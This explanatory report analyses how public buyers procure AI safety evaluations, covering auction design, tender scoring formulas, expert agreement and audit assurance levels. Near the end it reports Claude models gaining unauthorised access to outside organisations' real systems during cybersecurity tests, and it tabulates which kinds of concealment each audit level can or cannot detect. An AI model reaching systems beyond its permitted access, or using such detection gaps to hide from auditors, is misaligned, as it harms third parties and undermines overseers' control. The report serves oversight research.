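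Suppose an evaluator on a fixed fee can save £1,000 by skipping a day of testing. Professional pride aside, it gains by skipping the day unless the expected penalty is more than £1,000. That penalty is the chance that someone notices multiplied by what the evaluator would then lose. If nobody ever repeats the work, the chance is close to zero, whether the fee is £50,000 or £250,000. A higher fee therefore lets a conscientious firm test thoroughly, but it doesn't by itself stop a careless one from skipping the work and keeping the extra money as profit. If the auditee pays the auditor, a higher fee can even do harm, because the auditor has more to lose if an unhappy client leaves.

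| Remedy | Effect on leniency | Effect on low effort |
|---|---|---|
| A public body appoints and pays the auditor | Removes the main motive | None by itself |
| Higher fee | Can make it worse if the auditee can switch auditors | Helps if the buyer can tie the money to the work |
| Minimum testing days and a required list of tests | Little | Helps with whatever the buyer can specify |
| Back-check, an independent repeat of part of the work | Helps if it turns up findings that the auditor left out | Helps, because skipped work may come to light |
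| Repeat business for good work | Helps if the auditee doesn't choose | Helps if the buyer can recognise good work |

A government that chooses auditors itself, rather than letting companies choose their own, may replace lenient audits with low-effort ones if it awards the work to the lowest bidder.

The prospect of repeat business can secure quality even when the buyer could never prove poor quality in court. *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) models a buyer that holds the same auction repeatedly, and shows that it can get unverifiable quality by adjusting the reserve price, the highest price it will accept. Roughly, a high reserve price makes future contracts worth winning, and the buyer can lower it after bad work. But the buyer must be able to recognise bad work, and it often can't when an AI evaluation report lists no problems.

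### Two evaluators and one contract

Suppose a public buyer wants one test of a system that has a 20% chance of hiding a serious hazard. Evaluator A runs a standard set of prompts and has a 30% chance of finding the hazard if there is one. Its costs are £40,000 and it bids £50,000. Evaluator B brings in specialists, trains the model further and probes it for several weeks, and has an 80% chance of finding the hazard if there is one. Its costs are £220,000 and it bids £250,000. Both firms meet the buyer's minimum requirements and report everything they find. The costs and bids are invented, and the detection probabilities come from the earlier example.

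A wins any competition decided on price alone. Even if B gave up all its profit, its price would still be £170,000 higher than A's, so it can win only by cutting its test until it resembles A's.

Let *L* be the loss if the hazard goes undetected. With a prior chance *p* of a hazard and a detection probability *q*, the expected loss from a missed hazard is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. That comes to 0.14*L* with A and 0.04*L* with B. B charges £200,000 more and prevents an extra 0.1*L* of expected loss, so it becomes the better purchase once *L* exceeds £2 million. In general, the stake at which the dearer evaluator becomes worth its price is

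*L*\* = (price of B − price of A) / [*p* × (*q* of B − *q* of A)]

The table adds each evaluator's price to the expected loss that remains.

| Loss if the hazard goes undetected | No test | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.5m | £100,000 | £120,000 | £270,000 |
| £1m | £200,000 | £190,000 | £290,000 |
| £2m | £400,000 | £330,000 | £330,000 |
| £10m | £2,000,000 | £1,450,000 | £650,000 |

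A is the right choice when the stakes are modest, and when they are smallest the buyer should not pay for a test at all. When the stakes are £10 million, a buyer that picks A saves £200,000 on the fee but takes on an extra £1 million of expected loss.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one system in a hundred hides a hazard, the threshold rises from £2 million to £40 million. If the agency acts on only half of the warnings, it doubles to £4 million. In practice, the purchasing officer may not weigh the loss at all, because the £200,000 saving comes this year, while the loss may fall years later on benefit claimants or hospital patients.

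The winning bid may not even be low. If A knows that its only rival, B, can't bid below £220,000, A can bid £200,000 and still win. The buyer then pays four-fifths of B's price for a test that finds fewer than half as many hazards. Real contracts can attract this few bidders. NIST's order for cyber tasks, for example, drew only two bids.

The buyer can do these sums only if it can roughly estimate the two detection probabilities. If A and B look the same to it, picking the cheaper one is sensible. B then keeps losing bids, and eventually either leaves the market or starts selling A's test.

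### When an auction picks the wrong supplier

The buyer in a procurement auction depends on the quality of the winner's work, whereas someone auctioning a painting doesn't usually care which bidder wins. Manelli and Vincent (1992), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, argued that if sellers privately know the quality of what they offer, awarding the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest quality available.

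In the basic model, each seller has a quality level *q* that only it knows and that equals its cost. A seller paid *t* earns *t* − *q*. The buyer gets *v*(*q*) − *t*, where *v*(*q*) is the value of that quality to the buyer. An auction on price always selects the seller with the lowest *q*, however little its work is worth to the buyer.

The buyer can't solve this by favouring expensive firms, because cheap firms would then claim high costs too. Under any workable scheme, a cheap firm must have at least as good a chance of winning as an expensive one, so the most the buyer can do to hold back cheap, poor suppliers is to give every firm the same chance. Manelli and Vincent (1995) show that the best method is often to put the suppliers in some order and make each in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the price is high enough for a good firm to accept, the buyer gets a supplier of average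 quality instead of the worst one.

The same approach would help the buyer choosing between A and B, even if that buyer couldn't tell them apart. Suppose £10 million is at stake and the buyer offers £250,000 to one of the two at random. Half the time it greatly overpays A, but its expected total cost is £1.15 million, compared with £1.45 million if it takes the lowest bid.

Whether an auction or a flat offer is better depends on how value changes with cost. The key quantity is

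*v*(*c*) − *c* − *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

where *c* is the supplier's cost, and *F* and *f* describe how costs are spread across suppliers. The last term is the information rent, the extra profit that a firm can keep because the buyer doesn't know its true cost. If the whole expression falls as cost rises, cheap firms are the best buy and an ordinary auction is optimal, a result that goes back to the economist Roger Myerson in 1981. If it rises all the way, the buyer should choose at random.

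Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose a "lowball lottery auction" for the case where the expression first rises and then falls, so that only the cheapest suppliers are a worry. The buyer announces a floor price and accepts no bid below it. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Firms with costs below the floor bid exactly the floor, and if several do so, the buyer picks one at random and pays it the floor price. Low-cost firms can still win, but they can't improve their chances by undercutting each other.

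They illustrate this with two suppliers whose costs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer who values the work at 4*c* − 2*c*². If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, an ordinary auction gives the contract to the cheaper firm at a price of 0.6. Its work is worth 1.02, so the buyer gains 0.42. With a price floor of 0.75, each firm is equally likely to win. Their work is worth 1.35 on average, so the buyer gains 0.60 despite the higher price. But if the costs were 0.1 and 0.2, the same floor would make the buyer pay 0.75 for work worth 0.55 on average. Averaged over all possible costs, the buyer gains most with a floor of 0.75, about 0.37, compared with about 0.33 from either an ordinary auction or a pure lottery.

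More bidders can make an ordinary auction worse for the buyer. With ten suppliers instead of two in this example, the lowest-cost supplier probably has both cost and quality close to zero. The buyer's average gain falls to about 0.15 in an ordinary auction but rises slightly to 0.375 with the floor. If DSIT had awarded the Rethink Priorities contract on price alone, receiving 18 bids would have helped lower the price but also increased the risk of poor quality.

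Lopomo and colleagues fitted the model to Italian public works contracts to estimate the effect of a floor, measuring quality by delays and cost overruns. The best floor raised the government's gain by about 15% when they assumed the strongest link between cost and quality, and by about 2.5% when they assumed a link half as strong. They present this as a demonstration of the method, not as policy advice, and the model leaves out collusion and repeated dealings.

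A price floor isn't always the right restriction either. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, shows that in a wider class of cases the buyer should exclude only the ranges of bids where price competition damages quality most. If the cheapest AI evaluators had excellent automated tools, for example, while slightly more expensive ones were generalists who cut corners, a floor would stop the best-value firms from winning on price. Excluding a range of bids above theirs might work better.

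To set a floor or a gap, the buyer needs to know roughly how quality rises with cost, which is hard to observe for AI evaluations. Many public buyers use a cruder safeguard and reject "abnormally low" bids, such as those far below an engineer's estimate. Few people could make such an estimate for a thorough test of a new model, whereas road builders have long experience of what a kilometre of asphalt costs.

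### Quality that a contract can specify

If the contract can specify quality in terms a court could enforce, a scoring auction works better than a price floor. Each firm offers a price and a level of quality, and the buyer picks the offer with the highest score. In the standard model, the score is what the quality is worth to the buyer minus the price. Suppose the buyer values an extra day of testing at £2,000 and a firm can provide it for £1,500. If the firm adds the day and raises its price by £1,500, its score rises by £500. The firm keeps adding days until the next one would cost more than it is worth to the buyer.

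That is the efficient amount of testing, but more than is best for the buyer. Asking for more quality increases the most efficient firm's cost advantage, and the firm keeps much of that advantage as profit. A buyer that could commit in advance would do better to give quality slightly less credit than it is worth.

The model also applies only if the buyer can enforce the firm's promises. The buyer can check whether a firm supplied 40 testing days, but checking whether it achieved an 80% detection probability is much harder. If the buyer scores promises that it can't check, the contract may go to the firm that promises most.

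Even after a good firm wins, it may put its effort in the wrong place. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks for an employer (the principal) who can measure some of them only roughly or not at all. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result, and chooses the bonus rates to maximise

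*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½ *r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

Here *t* is the worker's effort on each task, *B* is the benefit of that effort and *C* is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain, which grows with the bonus rates *α*, the measurement noise Σ and the worker's dislike of risk *r*. The worker divides their effort to suit themselves, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

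An employer should reward a measurable task less when the worker's other tasks are harder to measure. A fixed wage is sometimes best, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the dispute over paying teachers according to test results, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. An AI evaluator paid per completed test has a similar reason to write many easy questions rather than spend a week on one odd answer. Price is easier to measure than anything else in the contract, so a lowest-price award draws effort towards cutting costs.

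Splitting the work can help. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give the first job stronger incentives. A public buyer could hire one contractor at a competitive fixed price to run a standard set of tests, and another at daily rates to explore the model freely.

Contracts also go wrong because plans change. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, compared a fixed price with a cost-plus contract, under which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. A fixed price encourages the supplier to save money but leads to costly haggling when the job changes. Their model favours cost-plus for more complex projects, where changes are more likely. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, set out a simpler version that leads to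 a rule of thumb. For a given plan, a fixed price is better if

cost saving > (chance of a change) × (extra loss from renegotiating)

Suppose a fixed-price contract would save £30,000 compared with cost-plus, but a change to the work would cost £100,000 more to sort out. The fixed price is cheaper on average as long as the chance of a change is below 30%. The chance can easily be higher in an AI evaluation, because the developer may release a new version halfway through or provide less access than it promised, or the model may do something alarming that nobody had planned to test.

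Builders' customers seem to choose in roughly this way when the law allows it. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis found that private customers for non-residential building in Northern California in the late 1990s negotiated 44% of their projects and put only 18% out to open bidding. They were more likely to negotiate larger and more complex projects. Public bodies used competitive bidding for 97% of theirs. Negotiating changes to a contract is expensive even for simple work such as highway paving, where Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated that adapting contracts cost 7.5–14% of the winning bid.

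Bidding on an incomplete plan can also reward firms that know where the plan will fail. A builder who spots a flaw that will later require profitable extra work can afford to bid low and win. An AI evaluator might notice that the specification omits a model's use of outside tools, bid low, and then charge extra for testing it. If the buyer never notices the omission, the evaluator can leave that testing out.

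A cost-plus contract solves the problem of changing plans, but the buyer still can't see how much effort the contractor makes. Having contractors compete on the fee is also risky because, as Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis warn, the most capable ones have better offers elsewhere and so ask for more. A buyer that picks the AI evaluators with the lowest daily rate may likewise get those who had no other offers.

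### The case for competing on price

Price competition leaves less room for favouritism than a panel that scores "team quality". It also limits padding, because a firm that adds needless staff risks losing to one that doesn't. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis's review of the theory cites the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, who showed that a seller gains more from one extra serious bidder than from any amount of bargaining power, and argued that the same holds for procurement. A public body that negotiates with a single evaluator gives up this advantage.

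A low bid may also be a sign of skill. A firm that has already built good test software can run it on a new model for little more than the cost of computing, while a newcomer has to build everything first. An experienced team may also find problems in two days that a weak team would miss in ten. If the cheapest evaluators are as good as the rest, the link between cost and quality in the models of Manelli and Vincent and of Lopomo and colleagues does not hold, and the case for price floors and lotteries, which depends on that link, fails.

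The buyer in the earlier example could instead spend B's £250,000 on five evaluators like A. If their misses were independent, the five would together find about 83% of hazards, slightly more than B. Independence is unlikely if they all run the same public test, but a buyer that can find cheap evaluators with different methods may do better to hire several of them than one expensive firm.

A lowest-price award is efficient if each extra pound that a more expensive supplier spends adds less than a pound of value. B's test costs £180,000 more to carry out than A's and prevents an extra 0.1*L* of expected loss, so society is better off with A if *L* is below £1.8 million. For the buyer, that threshold rises to £2 million because the buyer also pays B's larger profit.

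Choosing the lowest bid can work when the buyer loses little by ignoring differences in quality. That may be because the stakes are low, because the cheaper firms are just as good, or because the specification covers everything that matters and the buyer can check the work against it, so that the bids differ only in price. The work should also be predictable, since a low fixed price loses its appeal if the parties have to renegotiate it. Finally, the evaluator must have no stake in the verdict, because awarding the contract on price doesn't stop an evaluator from hiding what it finds.

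## How tender scores weigh price against quality

To find the best price-quality ratio, a public buyer usually multiplies each bid's price score and quality score by published weights and adds the results. The cheapest bidder often wins even when quality has a weight of 60% or 70%. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2021) collected 303 Dutch tenders that weighed both price and quality, and the lowest bid won 59% of them. In about half of those, the lowest bid also had the best quality score. In the rest, nearly three in ten of all the tenders, it beat a bid that the buyer had rated higher on quality.

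### The common formula

Buyers can turn a price into a score in dozens of ways. One of the most common is:

total = quality weight × quality score + price weight × 100 × (lowest price ÷ own price)

The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 50.

The European Commission used this formula in a 2025 tender for two chatbots that explain the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The specifications, *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (cited from a copy on a private website), set quality at 60% and price at 40%. The quality score has three parts: the technical approach (50 points), management and team (30), and long-term sustainability (20). The Commission rejects any bid that gets less than half marks on any part, and if two bids tie, the cheaper one wins.

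The directorate-general that ran this tender also houses the AI Office, so the six-lot AI safety tender may have used similar rules, but its public notice gives no weights. The European Commission varies the weights between tenders. Its *New methodologies to assess inequality* (2026), a tender for economic research, uses 70/30, and its *Framework contract* (2026), for support with a radioisotope programme, uses 60/40.

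Three invented bids show how much depends on the details. (They have nothing to do with evaluators A and B in the previous section.)

| Bid | Quality | Price | Total at 70/30 | Total at 60/40 | Total at 60/40 if C also bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | €1.8m | **83.0** | 80.7 | **67.3** |
| B | 75 | €1.2m | 82.5 | **85.0** | 65.0 |
| C | 40 | €0.6m | – | – | 64.0 |

At 70/30, A earns 63 points for quality (0.7 × 90) and 20 for price (30 × 1.2 ÷ 1.8). If only A and B bid, A wins only when the quality weight is above about 69%. A's lead at 70% is so small that if the panel had given A 89 for quality instead of 90, B would have won with a price €600,000 lower.

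The same shift in weights could change the outcome for the two evaluators in the previous section, who bid £50,000 and £250,000. Suppose the panel somehow scored them at their detection probabilities, 30 and 80. The thorough evaluator would win at 70/30, by 62 points to 51, but the cheap one would win at 60/40, by 58 to 56. With £10 million at stake, the change would leave the buyer £800,000 worse off on average. A minimum quality score of 50 would prevent this by excluding the cheap evaluator.

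### What a quality point is worth

The formula implies a price for quality, although the buyer may never have worked it out. One more quality point adds the quality weight to a bid's total. A small price rise reduces the total by 100 × price weight × lowest price ÷ own price², for each extra euro. Setting the two equal gives:

euros per quality point = (quality weight × own price²) ÷ (100 × price weight × lowest price)

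This holds for small changes to any bid except the cheapest. When only A and B bid, one more quality point is worth €40,500 to A at a 60/40 quality-to-price weighting, and €63,000 at 70/30.

Because the bidder's own price is squared, the formula lets expensive bidders charge more for each extra quality point. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) gives the example of an organisation buying office printers with a 70% weight on price and three equally weighted quality criteria. A supplier that meets one criterion can charge €30,000 more than a supplier that meets none and still get the same total score. Meeting a second lets it charge another €42,000, and a third another €63,000. A buyer of AI evaluations might well want to pay most for the last few points, since a clean report is highly reassuring only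 when the evaluator misses very little. But that should be a deliberate choice, and the study finds that practitioners often don't know the formula works this way.

The lowest price also affects how much a quality point is worth. When C enters with a bid at half of B's price, the value of a quality point to A doubles to €81,000, even though A's work hasn't changed.

Bidders therefore can't learn much from a published weight alone. Lehtonen and Virtanen (2022), in *Choosing the most economically advantageous tender using a multi-criteria decision analysis approach*, give the example of a car buyer who says that price matters four times as much as top speed. This statement is meaningful only if the buyer also gives the ranges, such as prices from €15,000 to €20,000 and speeds from 150 to 200 km/h. EU law requires public buyers to publish the weights. But under the European Court of Justice's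 *TNS Dimarso* ruling, which Lehtonen and Virtanen cite, buyers need not disclose the exact scoring method in advance, as long as it doesn't alter the criteria or their weights.

The spread of the quality scores matters as much as the weight given to quality. Many panels avoid extreme marks, and if every bid scores between 70 and 80, most of the quality scale goes unused. The table shows how much more a better bid can cost than the cheapest one and still beat it.

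| Quality lead over the cheapest bid | 30/70 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| 10 points | 4% | 18% | 30% | 67% |
| 15 points | 7% | 29% | 54% | 150% |
| 30 points | 15% | 82% | 233% | No limit |

At 70/30, a bid that leads by only 5 points on quality loses if it costs 14% more. Adding specialists and several weeks of testing will usually raise the price by more than that. The 30/70 column shows the minimum quality weight that the Commission has proposed for EU procurement. At that weight, a bid with a 15-point lead would lose under this formula if it cost 8% more than the cheapest, so the minimum would often produce the same winner as a price-only award. The DSIT contract that gave quality a weight of 70 and price 20 would fall between the last two columns, if DSIT used this formula and the bids were equal on social value.

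Individual quality criteria count for even less. In the chatbot tender, the team's qualifications and experience make up 10 of the 100 quality points, or 6% of the total score. A bidder with full marks for its team gains 3 points over one with half marks, but loses that advantage if its price is about 8% above the lowest bid. That would be very little weight for the team in an AI evaluation, where the result depends heavily on who does the work.

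The "no limit" entry reflects the opposite problem. A bidder whose lead on quality is worth more than all the points for price can charge anything and still win. Stilger and colleagues tested this on 382 real tenders by setting the quality weight to 80% and multiplying the winner's price by 50. Under the common formula, the same bid still won about 10% of the tenders. A specialist who knows that no rival comes close on quality could exploit this, unless the buyer sets a maximum price.

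### Bids that lose but change the winner

In the example, C comes last, but its bid makes A win instead of B. Without C, A leads B by 9 points on quality and trails by 13.3 on price. C's low price halves the price scores of both A and B, which shrinks B's lead on price to 6.7 points. It also raises the most A can charge and still win, from about €1.55 million against B alone to almost €2.2 million.

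Researchers call this rank reversal, and it can happen whenever a bid's score depends on other bids. Schotanus and colleagues tested whether an extra losing bid could have changed the winner in 211 of their Dutch tenders. It could have in 19.0% of tenders with no minimum quality score and in 8.1% of those with one. These figures don't show how often rank reversal actually happens, because the hypothetical bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real one. When the researchers instead removed the cheapest bid, the winner changed in only about one tender in 40.

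Stilger and colleagues found similarly low rates when they removed bids one at a time from 315 tenders. With the common formula, removing the winner promoted someone other than the runner-up in 1.9% of tenders. They conclude the risk is very small in practice, while Schotanus and colleagues think public buyers should almost never use such formulas. The risk is probably higher than average for AI evaluations, because bids for an open-ended test of a new model are likely to vary more in price than bids for printers. In simulations by Schotanus and colleagues, reversals almost vanished when prices were close together and more than doubled when the spread of prices rose from 20% to 30%.

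A bidder could also cause a reversal on purpose. Stilger and colleagues warn that a firm could submit a bid it doesn't expect to win, to help a friend. A buyer should at least check for this in a field where the same few specialists keep joining each other's teams.

Rank reversal has also led to a lawsuit. A Dutch municipality dropped its winning supplier after the first delivery because the product lacked a promised feature. It ran the formula again on the two remaining bids, and the firm that had come third beat the firm that had come second. The second-placed firm sued and lost because all the bidders had known the method. However, the appeal court said the municipality should have explained in advance what it would do if a winner dropped out.

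### Thresholds, fixed budgets and very low bids

A quality threshold is the minimum quality score a bid must reach before the buyer considers its price. In the example, a threshold of 60 removes C, so B wins again at 60/40. The Commission's threshold of 50 would do the same. For AI evaluations, a threshold prevents a very low price from making up for a test that is too weak to be useful.

But a threshold makes price more important among the bids that pass. If their quality scores all fall between 60 and 100, they can differ by at most 40 points, while their price scores can still differ by almost 100. By the reasoning of Schotanus and colleagues, this raises the importance of price relative to quality by a factor of 2.5. A buyer can correct for this by stretching the passing quality scores over the full scale, so that 60 becomes 0 and 100 stays 100. A's 90 then becomes 75 and B's 75 becomes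 37.5. At 60/40, A wins by 71.7 points to 62.5. Without this correction, a buyer that adds a threshold to protect quality may choose the cheaper of two good bids more often than it intended.

In a fixed-budget tender, the buyer announces what it will pay and bidders compete only on what they offer for the money. The EU directive allows this. With a budget of €1.2 million, A would have to cut its plan by a third, and the panel would compare the reduced plan with B's offer. No bidder can win by undercutting the others or distort the scores with an unusual price. However, the buyer gives up any saving from price competition and has to set the budget carefully, since the best evaluators will stay away if it is too low and the buyer will overpay a weak firm if it is too high. The outcome also depends entirely on the panel's judgement. Publishing a maximum budget, as the Commission did for its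 six AI safety lots, is different because bidders can still compete on price by bidding below it.

The rules on abnormally low bids are a weaker protection. They let a buyer ask a bidder to explain a suspiciously cheap offer and reject it if the explanation is poor. Stilger and colleagues report that various countries look for bids more than 20% below the average. With all three bids in the contest, the average is €1.2 million, so C falls below the €960,000 threshold. If only A and B bid, the average is €1.5 million and B is exactly at the threshold. The test depends on who else bids, and if every firm plans a thin evaluation, none of their bids will look abnormal.

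An explanation may also be good, for example that C already owns its test software. The buyer then has to judge whether the software finds hazards, which is the question it was already trying to answer. Article 67 of the EU directive requires specifications that let buyers verify what bidders tell them, and buyers must check when in doubt. They can verify a CV more easily than a promise to search thoroughly.

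### Other formulas

Stilger and colleagues collected 38 formulas and ran 27 of them on the 382 tenders. Two formulas gave the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders, depending on the pair. The table applies five formulas to the example, with weights of 60/40 where the formula uses weights.

| How the formula treats price | Winner of A and B | Winner of A, B and C | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
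| Lowest price ÷ own price | B | A | A losing bid can change the winner |
| 2 − own price ÷ lowest price | B | C | One very low bid can wipe out the others' price scores |
| Position between the highest and lowest price | B | B, by one point | Small price differences can count in full |
| Price ÷ quality score | B | C | Ignores the weights |
| Price minus €30,000 for each quality point | B | B | The buyer must set the value of a point in advance |

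The formula based on the highest and lowest price is risky when prices are close. In one real tender, a bid with a quality score of 75 cost only 4% more than a bid with a score of 29. Under the common formula, the cheaper bid would win only if price had a weight above 92%. Under the high-low formula, it would win with a price weight above 32%, because it gets every point for price and the other bid gets none. A buyer using the high-low formula at 60/40 would therefore choose a far worse bid to save about 4%.

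The last formula in the table avoids rank reversal because each bid's score depends only on that bid. B wins if the buyer values a quality point at between about €17,000 and €40,000. A wins above that range, and C wins below it. Choosing the figure is difficult because it depends on rough estimates of detection probability and possible harm. A 60/40 weighting makes the same trade-off, but doesn't require the buyer to state or defend the value of a quality point.

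Lehtonen and Virtanen recommend a more flexible method of this kind. Officials first score the possible levels of each criterion from 0 to 1, according to how much they value them. If they think going from 20 to 30 testing days is worth as much as going from 30 to 60, then 20 days scores 0, 30 days scores 0.5 and 60 days scores 1. They then weight the criteria by comparing how much they value moving each one from its worst level to its best. Lehtonen and Virtanen tried this with procurement staff on a past purchase by the Finnish Defence Forces, and judged that it captured what the buyer wanted more reliably than the usual formulas. Rescoring one past tender is weak evidence that the method would lead to better purchases.

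Countries differ on whether to allow formulas that score bids against each other. Portugal bans them, South Africa requires one for price when a tender uses several criteria, and Finland's electronic tendering systems use them by default. The Dutch office that supplied Schotanus and colleagues with most of their tenders now uses them only in exceptional cases.

### How well experts judge proposals

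All of these formulas take the panel's quality scores as given. The closest evidence on how much experts agree about AI safety proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which first measured how well people judge safety research in order to test whether AI models can judge it. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

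Researchers matched a colleague's preference 77% of the time on 92 selected pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another single researcher had scored both proposals.

Without that selection, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, which is 50%. When they compared proposals on the same question before any discussion, they agreed with colleagues outside their own pair 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement across all comparisons was 49%. It rose to 68% only for the judgements in which researchers were strongly confident, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

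Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or both researchers found the text confusing. A public buyer can reduce such errors by asking bidders for clarification. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which published criteria should partly prevent. A further 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave or whether a technique would work. Those disagreements are harder to remove, and an AI evaluation tender is likely to produce many of them.

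Tender panels have some advantages over these researchers. They can look at a bidder's staff and past work, they usually combine several people's marks, and real bids probably differ more than proposals written by one AI model. But a panel has to rank every bid, so it can't set aside the comparisons it feels unsure about, and the bidders are trying to impress it. The 77% is therefore best read as what experts can manage when one proposal is clearly better, and a panel choosing between close bids may do much worse. Agreement also doesn't prove that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

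Unreliable scores weaken the case for weighting quality very heavily. If quality counts for 80% and price for 20%, a five-point error in marking quality can cancel out a 25% difference in price, so the buyer may pay a quarter more for a bid that is no better. At 60/40, the same error can cancel out only an 8% difference.

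## What time, money and access change in an AI evaluation

A more expensive bid is worth choosing only if the extra money pays for work that uncovers more hazards. Evaluators spend that money mainly on expert time, computing, elicitation, comparisons with human performance, trials with human participants, and secure facilities. A firm that wants to bid low can spend less on any of these.

### Where the money goes

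Experts design the tests, read what the model wrote and decide whether it matters. They spend much of their time on elicitation. Running the model also means paying for computing, and the bill grows with every repeated attempt.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks as the model. If three specialists each spend four hours on each of 50 tasks, the baseline takes 600 hours and costs £60,000 at a hypothetical rate of £100 an hour. The cost rises as models improve, because tasks that still challenge a model tend to take people longer.

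Uplift studies can cost far more, because small effects need many participants. A standard formula for the size of each group is

participants per group = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the success rates without and with the model. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raises success from 10% to 30%, the study needs about 59 people per group. If it raises success from 10% to 20%, the study needs 196. At an invented £1,000 per participant, the smaller study costs £118,000 and the larger one £392,000. The smaller study would detect a doubling from 10% to 20% only about one time in three. A buyer could therefore pay for a properly run trial, read that the model made no significant difference, and be badly misled.

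Secure facilities protect the developer's secrets and isolate the test from the outside world. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors working on company premises, using monitored devices, or running tests inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip. Anthropic and AISI have tried using enclaves for evaluations that protect both the developer and the evaluator, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

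Weak isolation of a test environment can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases.

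### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ in how long the auditors work, what they may see, and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
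| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and internals; any company decision or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
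| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. By their estimate, a public buyer could not have bought level 3 or 4 at the time, whatever its budget.

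A recent case shows what an auditor with level 1 access can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An auditor who tested the public service would probably have found the filters working and relied on the company's account of where else they ran. A level 2 auditor might have found the gap, but only by choosing to examine the contractors' traffic.

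Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and do not break them down into staff, computing and other expenses. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, so they know the work but also stand to gain if buyers come to see such prices as normal. The estimates are at least the right order of magnitude for some purchases. FutureHouse's £235,084 contract with DSIT was worth roughly $300,000, though it covered only biology.

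The framework also does not estimate how much the detection probability rises from one level to the next, the figure a buyer most needs. Suppose that level 1 costs $450,000, level 2 costs $1 million, and the system has a 20% chance of hiding a serious hazard. If level 2 raises the detection probability by 20 percentage points, the earlier formula for comparing two evaluators shows that it is worth the extra $550,000 when the possible loss exceeds $13.75 million. If it adds only 5 points, the loss must exceed $55 million.

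### More attempts and larger budgets

A low-budget test can understate a capability by giving the model too few tries. If a model completes a task on 10% of its attempts, a single attempt misses the capability 90% of the time, and five attempts all fail 59% of the time. A criminal using the same model who can see whether an attack worked, and can make 50 attempts, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

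Each attempt may also be too short. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change when models get more inference compute. Most of them are at AISI, a public body that also buys evaluations. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results from two sets of cybersecurity tests, which covered an overlapping group of ten models.

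In the main experiment, each model could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the limit rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The researchers ran every task five times under each condition.

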